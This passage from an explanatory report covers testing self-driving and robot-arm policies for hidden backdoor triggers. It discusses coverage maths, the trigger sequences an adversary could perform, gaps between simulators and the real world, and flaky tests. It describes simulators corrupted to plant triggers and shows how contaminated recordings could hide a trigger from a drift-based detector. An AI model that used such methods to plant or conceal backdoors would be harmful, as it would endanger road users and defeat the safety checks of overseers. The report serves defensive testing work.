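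Waymo filed two recalls on the same day in November, one over closed lanes and one over police hand signals, each covering 4,488 vehicles. In May, a Waymo taxi had correctly stopped for an officer directing traffic, but passing vehicles then hid the officer from view. When the junction ahead looked clear, the taxi moved off without permission and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction. Tiền Phong reports that the driving system did not keep applying the officer's instruction while he was hidden. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo completed the software update for this problem on 6 November.

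Of the three cases, this one is closest to a trigger that unfolds over time. An officer, a passing van and a clear junction are all ordinary, and the car had handled the officer's signal correctly. It failed after events happened in a particular order. A simulator could include everything in the scene and still miss the failure if the simulated officer always stayed visible.

### Measuring coverage

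Developers can measure how much of a chosen set of conditions their tests have covered. One way is to divide the range of each parameter into intervals. With five parameters, such as two speeds, two distances and the brightness of the light, and ten intervals for each, there are 10⁵ = 100,000 cells. If N runs fall at random among K equally likely cells, the expected share that receives at least one run is

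1 − (1 − 1/K)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−N/K)

A hundred thousand runs cover about 63% of the cells, and 300,000 cover about 95%. With 20 parameters there are 10²⁰ cells, so no realistic number of runs will cover more than a tiny fraction. A covered cell may have had only one run, and the policy may behave differently elsewhere in the same cell.

Another way to measure coverage is to keep a catalogue of scenarios, such as a wrong-way driver, a cyclist at dusk or a closed lane, and report the share on which the policy has been tested. A catalogue is easy for a regulator to read, but it can make a test of one simulated flood look like a test of floods in general.

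Testers can also count combinations of factors. Suppose there are ten factors, including weather, road type and the behaviour of the nearest car, with four options each. Running every full combination takes 4¹⁰ ≈ 1.05 million tests. Many testers settle for pairs, so that every option of one factor appears at least once with every option of each other factor. There are

45 pairs of factors × 16 pairs of options = 720

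combinations to cover, and each test covers 45 of them. So the tester needs at least 16 tests, and in practice a few dozen will do. A construction zone together with another freeway hazard would be in such a set, if both were among the options.

A random test has one chance in 4⁵ = 1,024 of containing a trigger that needs five factors to have particular values, so a set of 30 tests that covers every pair would contain it only about 3% of the time. Ordinary pair coverage also ignores the order of events, which mattered in the collision after the hand signal.

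All three measures are fractions, and the tester chooses the denominator. If a catalogue has 1,000 scenarios and the policy has been tested on 950, coverage is 95%. If the tester deletes the other 50, coverage rises to 100% without any new tests. A trigger that isn't in the catalogue affects neither number. Full coverage therefore shows only that the policy has been tested on every scenario in the catalogue, not how it behaves in conditions outside it.

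For natural failures, road data can give some idea of how much the list leaves out. The Good–Turing estimate does this by counting the types of encounter that have come up exactly once. If a fleet has recorded 100,000 encounters and 40 types appeared only once, the chance that the next encounter is of a completely new type is about 40/100,000, or 0.04%. This assumes that future encounters come from the same traffic as past ones, which isn't true when an adversary stages a scene.

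### What an adversary could actually perform

Supporters of searching reasonably answer the problem of endless possibilities by pointing out that an adversary has to produce the trigger in the physical world, where many conceivable triggers are impractical. Chen, Feng and colleagues make this argument about pixel patterns. An attacker usually can't alter the image inside the car's camera and has to use a printed patch or an object, whose appearance changes with distance, angle and light. This is one reason they studied the motion of cars.

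Motion is limited too. Their adversary wants to avoid collisions and obviously aggressive driving, so the tester can leave out many violent manoeuvres. A human driver also can't time the pedals to a tenth of a second. If the trigger lasts three seconds and five moves are available at each of 30 steps, there are 5³⁰ ≈ 9 × 10²⁰ possible sequences. But if the driver can reliably choose only between accelerating, coasting, light braking and hard braking, and can change only every half second, there are just 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences. The adversary can rely on the trigger only if it tolerates small errors, so trying each sequence once from the right starting position has a good chance of setting it off. At one second per run, that takes a little over an hour.

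This also helps with a trigger that gives no signal until it is complete, because the tester can try every practical sequence without guidance. Two cars have 4,096² ≈ 16.8 million combinations, which a thousand computers could run in under five hours. Three cars would take the same computers about two years. But coordinating several cars is difficult for the adversary as well, and Chen, Feng and colleagues found that the attack became less reliable as the trigger involved more cars.

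These figures cover only one starting position on one road. An adversary can easily wait for rain or choose a particular junction, and the trigger may depend on those conditions. With a hundred junctions and ten kinds of weather, the 4,096 sequences for a single car become about 4.1 million. An adversary with a computer-controlled car could also time its movements much more precisely than a human driver could.

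Practical constraints rule out fewer triggers for a robot arm. In a factory, the camera is often fixed and the lighting hardly changes, so the main objections to a printed pattern are much weaker. Anyone with access to the workbench could show the camera a pattern by leaving a printed mug there. The tester would have to consider who has that access and what they could plausibly leave on the bench, and even a short list of objects allows an enormous number of printed designs.

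## Does the simulator report what the real world would do?

A search can try the right sequence of moves and still miss the trigger if the simulator gets the outcome wrong. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a policy behaves in a simulator and how it behaves in the physical world. Much of this gap comes from unintentional modelling errors, such as simulated brakes that grip too well. A simulator can also give wrong results because someone has tampered with it.

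### Failures that exist on only one side

Suppose the intersection car has 18 metres in which to stop for cross traffic, and a trigger makes it brake 0.3 seconds late. At 14 metres per second, the delay adds 4.2 metres. The real brakes slow the car by 6.5 metres per second squared, but the simulator assumes 8. The braking distance is v²/2a, so the car needs these distances to stop:

| | Clean policy | Triggered policy |
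|---|---|---|
| In the simulator | 12.3 m | 16.5 m |
| On the road | 15.1 m | 19.3 m |

The simulator has produced the trigger, and the policy has responded to it. But a tester who records only collisions sees two safe stops in simulation, even though the triggered car runs into the traffic on the road.

A simulator can also report crashes that would not happen in the real world. If the simulated brakes slowed the car at only 5 metres per second squared, even the clean policy would need 19.6 metres to stop and would crash in every run. A developer might spend weeks on this failure, or train the car to brake so early that the car behind hits it. A defender looking for sabotage might reject a sound policy or accuse an honest supplier.

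Failures that occur only in the simulator are easier to deal with than those that occur only on the road, because the tester can try to reproduce them somewhere more accurate. Beard and Baheri's search does this automatically, discarding any failure that is not plausible in their most detailed simulator. The tester cannot check a road-only failure this way, because it never appears in the simulator.

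### The same test in two simulators

If two simulators disagree about the result of the same test, at least one of them is inaccurate. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) repeated tests of a driver-assistance system in a second commercial simulator to see whether the results would be consistent, a question it described as unstudied. Later studies have measured how often the results differ.

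*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) ran 592 driving scenarios in both a simple and a detailed simulator, using two driving systems that also run on research vehicles. The simple simulators gave the driving system the exact positions of other road users and used a basic model of how a car moves. The detailed ones had more realistic physics and graphics.

The simple and detailed simulators agreed on whether the car passed in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other. These rates overstate how well the simulators agree on failures, because the car passed most scenarios in both. It failed in both simulators in only 1.7% of scenarios, or about 4% to 7% of those it failed in at least one.

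They also trained a program to predict when the two simulators would agree, so that it could send only the doubtful scenarios to the detailed one. This found about twice as many confirmed failures as using the detailed simulator alone for the same time. But when they reran a sample of the tests that had passed in the simple simulator, 20% of the emergency-braking tests and 16% of the motorway lane-change tests failed in the detailed one.

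Searching only in the simple simulator can miss many failures that occur in the detailed one. In a scenario where another car cuts in, six such searches ran 3,675 tests without finding one failure that also occurred in the detailed simulator. Searches in the detailed simulator found an average of 129 failures in 320 tests. Nobody knows how many of those 129 would happen on a real road, because the detailed simulator is also an approximation.

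Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, compared three driving simulators, BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey. They tested three lane-keeping neural networks by searching for roads on which the car left its lane. They counted a failure as confirmed if it happened in all five repeats in each simulator the search had not used. On average, only 47% of the failures found in one simulator recurred in the other two.

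When the search used two simulators at once and favoured roads on which they agreed, 70% of the failures it found also occurred in the third. This comparison somewhat favours the pairs, because their failures had to recur in only one other simulator instead of two.

The best pair also depended on the network. BeamNG and Donkey together gave confirmation rates of 99% and 98% for two networks, but only 25% for the third. A buyer who chose that pair because it had worked well on the other two networks could have been badly misled about the third.

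Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco treat a failure as a real defect if it recurs in all three simulators, and otherwise as a fault of a particular simulator. This is a reasonable way to decide what to fix first, but a defender should be more careful about discarding failures, because the only simulator that shows a crash may also be the only one that models its cause.

### The same test twice

Even a single simulator can give different results when the same test is repeated. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin repeated 220 short driving tests in CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator. They kept the driving software and scenarios the same, yet 43.6% of the tests (about 96) were flaky, meaning that they sometimes gave a different outcome. Collisions with other vehicles were among the results that changed most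 often.

In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 tests in 1,000 were flaky. The driving system was also different and the MetaDrive scenes had no pedestrians or cyclists, so the gap between the two figures can't be attributed to the simulators alone.

A tester can make a simulator's random choices repeatable by fixing the random seed, the number from which the program generates them, but runs can still vary. CARLA runs on a game engine, which may do calculations in parallel without guaranteeing their order. A tiny difference early in a run can grow until one run ends in a crash and the next does not. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists similar causes of variation for a mobile robot, including rounding in calculations, the timing of camera images and communication delays.

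*DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found less variation in tests of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Of 6,158 scenarios, 187 (3%) had a different collision outcome when repeated. In one, the car avoided a crash in 16 of 20 runs. Apollo's path planner always gave the same output for the same input, but the input reached it at slightly different times in each run.

Huai and colleagues recorded the messages inside the driving system and fed them back to the planner. This reproduced the faulty plans behind 658 collisions every time, in 44% to 78% less time than rerunning whole scenarios took. The method helps developers investigate crashes that have already appeared in a test, but it can't find new ones.

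Flaky tests make triggers harder to find. Suppose a trigger sequence causes a crash in four out of 20 identical runs because it depends on precise timing. A search that tries the sequence once will miss the crash 80% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the search must run the sequence 14 times, since 0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.04. Running every candidate 14 times makes the search 14 times as long.

Some testers discard flaky tests, which are tests that give inconsistent results. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports discarding the 1% to 5% of its tests that were flaky. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) studied whether a program could recognise flaky tests from fewer runs. Removing these tests makes sense when building a clean dataset, but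 a defender who did so might delete the only runs in which a trigger worked.

### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

The driving studies above compare simulators with each other. To measure how much a simulator differs from reality, a tester has to run the same scenes in both. For a robot arm, this means placing a real object on a real table, copying the scene into the simulator and recording whether the policy succeeds in each.

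Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use such pairs to correct a much larger number of simulated runs. In the simplest version of their method,

estimated real success rate = average of the simulated runs + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs

Suppose a robot arm succeeds in 90% of 10,000 simulated runs. The tester also runs 100 pairs, with these results:

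| | Succeeds in reality | Fails in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in simulation | 83 | 7 |
| Fails in simulation | 3 | 7 |

If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the difference is −1 in seven pairs, +1 in three and 0 in the other 90. The average is −0.04, so the real results are four percentage points lower and the corrected estimate is 90% − 4% = 86%.

The uncertainty depends on how widely the differences are spread. Their variance is

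(7 + 3)/100 − 0.04² ≈ 0.098

The variance of the simulated results is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Each variance is divided by its number of runs, so the standard error of the estimate is

√(0.098/100 + 0.09/10,000) ≈ 0.0315

The 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side, which gives 86% plus or minus 6.2 points. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the 100 pairs, so a million simulated runs would only reduce the margin to about 6.1 points.

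The 100 real runs alone would have given an interval of 6.8 points on either side, so the simulator helped only a little. The tester would have needed about 121 real runs to get the same precision without it.

Now suppose the simulator still gives 90% and reality 86%, but 12 pairs succeed only in simulation and eight succeed only in reality. The average difference is still −4 points, but the variance of the differences is about 0.198 and the interval widens to 8.7 points on either side. The tester would get a narrower interval from the real runs alone. The correction helps only if the differences within pairs vary less than the real results do.

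Badithela and colleagues compared a real robot arm's scores with simulated ones. They used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. Their first policy had learned to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested how well it handled other objects. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. With 60 pairs of real and simulated trials and 700 extra simulations, the confidence interval was 0.16 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone. Reaching the narrower interval therefore took over a quarter fewer real trials than it would have without simulation.

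They tested the second policy, a general-purpose one, from several starting positions. With four positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was over 20%. When they left out the hardest position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulator was no help. Its results reflected that one position was harder than the others, but did not predict which objects the robot would drop when starting from the easier positions.

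The two policies learned by imitating demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. This should matter little for the method, since the correction uses only the results of the runs.

### Why the correction is no help with an unseen trigger

The confidence interval is valid only if the tester draws all the scenes from the same distribution and chooses at random which ones to repeat on the robot. It does not apply to scenes an adversary chooses, because the adversary does not draw them from that distribution.

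Suppose a printed pattern makes the robot arm throw whatever it is holding, and the pattern appears by chance in one scene out of a hundred million. The chance that any of the 100 pairs contains it is one in a million, so the corrected estimate will be about 86% whether or not the policy has the trigger.

Adding the pattern to the simulator is not enough to solve the problem. Suppose the tester runs 1,000 simulated scenes with the pattern, but the simulated camera blurs it and the policy succeeds in 90% of them. Applying the correction from the ordinary pairs again gives an estimate of 86%. On the real robot, where the camera sees the pattern clearly, the success rate might be 5%. The correction misses this gap because the ordinary pairs measure the simulator's error only in scenes without the pattern.

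The tester would need real-world runs with the pattern in view. This is practical once a search has found a suspicious pattern, but not for every pattern that someone could print.

### A dishonest simulator

The simulator errors discussed so far were accidental, but errors can also be deliberate. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* that a policy trained in a deliberately corrupted simulator could carry a hidden trigger onto a physical robot while scoring close to normal in ordinary tests. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Fox in the Henhouse* that there is a similar risk when a developer's policy trains alongside policies supplied by outsiders.

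An honest developer can therefore deliver a backdoored policy without knowing it. A buyer needs to ask which simulator and other components the developer used, as well as who trained the policy.

A compromised simulator does the most harm when it is used for both training and testing, as simulators often are. The defences that learn normal behaviour all assume a clean environment. If the simulator is compromised, the recordings of "normal" behaviour may include triggered states, and the defence may learn to accept them.

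The earlier drift calculation shows how much this could matter. There, a jump in the probability of accelerating from 0.10 to 0.30 helped raise the drift to 9, against a clean average of 1.5. If contaminated recordings had widened the standard deviation for accelerating from 0.05 to 0.20 and left everything else the same, the drift would have been

½ × (1 + 1 + 1) = 1.5

which is exactly average. The program would have seen no reason to intervene.

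The recordings may also be free of triggers, if the simulator shows none during testing. The filter would then work as intended, but the defender can't tell which case applies by looking at that simulator's data.

If the simulator misrepresents the real world, a reference policy trained in it could carry the same trigger as the policy under test. An independently sourced policy is therefore a useful reference only if its developer also used a different simulator.

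Validation against measurements, which the UN rules require in some form, is better at catching errors than tampering. A simulator could match the measured braking distance on every surface and still be rigged to give false results in rare situations that the comparison never covers.

### Inspecting the source

The most direct check is to read the simulator's source code, build a copy from it and compare that copy with the one the supplier delivered. If both copies are fully repeatable, the defender can send them the same actions and compare the results step by step. If the supplied copy differed from the built one at random in one step out of 10,000, comparing 30,000 independent steps would reveal a difference with 95% probability.

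This comparison assumes that nobody has tampered with the published source. If the source contains the same tampering, both copies will behave identically, and only someone who reads the code closely will find it. That person would also have to read the physics engine, the graphics engine and the many other libraries that a modern simulator depends on, and check again after each update.

Repeatability is useful for security as well as testing. If untampered copies of a simulator often give different results, the comparison is much weaker, because the defender will probably put a suspicious difference down to ordinary variation.

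Some simulators offer little to inspect. A commercial vendor may not release its code. In a generated world, much of the behaviour comes from the weights of a neural network, and no line of code specifies what a braking car should look like. Inspection is also poor at finding honest mistakes, since a braking strength of 8 metres per second squared looks sensible even when it is wrong.

### Testing in a second simulator

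A defender who suspects that the training simulator was tampered with can use a different simulator to record normal behaviour and search for triggers. The attacker then has no direct control over the tests. This is probably the best way to get a large amount of clean data, provided the second simulator is independent of the first.

Simulators with different names can still share faults. Udacity and Donkey, for example, are both built with Unity, a commercial game engine, so a fault in Unity could affect both. Two simulators may also share maps, vehicle models or recordings of traffic. The defender has to compare their components as well as their suppliers.

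Moving a policy between simulators can be difficult too. Osikowicz and colleagues note that a driving system developed for CARLA can't run in MetaDrive without substantial adaptation. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco found that one of their networks failed consistently in all three simulators, so they retrained it on data from all of them. A developer can retrain a policy this way, but a buyer with only black-box access can't. Retraining also changes the policy, so a test of the new version may not show what the old one would do.

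Even when the same policy runs in both, tampering is hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreements. At the rates Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues measured, 10,000 scenarios would produce between 2,150 and 3,770 ordinary disagreements, which would take 360 to 630 hours to investigate at ten minutes each.

A second simulator may also be unable to produce the trigger, or may draw it slightly differently, so that it has no effect.

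### Comparing with hardware

Tests on the real robot or car avoid the simulator altogether, and recordings from its sensors are a better source of clean data. The difficulty is the quantity. PolicyGuard learned normal behaviour from 20,000 episodes of up to 200 steps. At ten steps a second, episodes of that length would take

20,000 × 200 / 10 = 400,000 seconds

or about 111 hours, not counting the time to reset the robot after each one. The observation filter is less demanding. In one of the Atari tests it used 12,000 steps, which a car would record in 20 minutes. In practice the car would have to drive for much longer, because observations a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical.

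Real recordings are clean only if nobody stages the trigger while the robot is collecting them. This is fairly easy to ensure on a private test track, but a track lacks the variety of ordinary traffic. Public roads have that variety, but the defender has to trust that no adversary was among the other drivers.

Hardware tests are most useful for checking triggers that a search has already found. Suppose an oncoming car's braking pattern makes the policy crash in 19 out of 20 simulated runs. The defender can repeat the pattern on a track, with a soft dummy in place of the cross traffic. If the pattern worked equally well in reality, the chance of five safe runs out of five would be 0.05⁵, or about three in ten million. Five safe runs would be strong evidence that the simulator had exaggerated the problem, provided the track test reproduced the pattern accurately.

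The defender can do this for only a few dozen sequences, and will choose the ones that caused crashes in the simulator. A trigger that works on the road but looks harmless in the simulator would not be among them.
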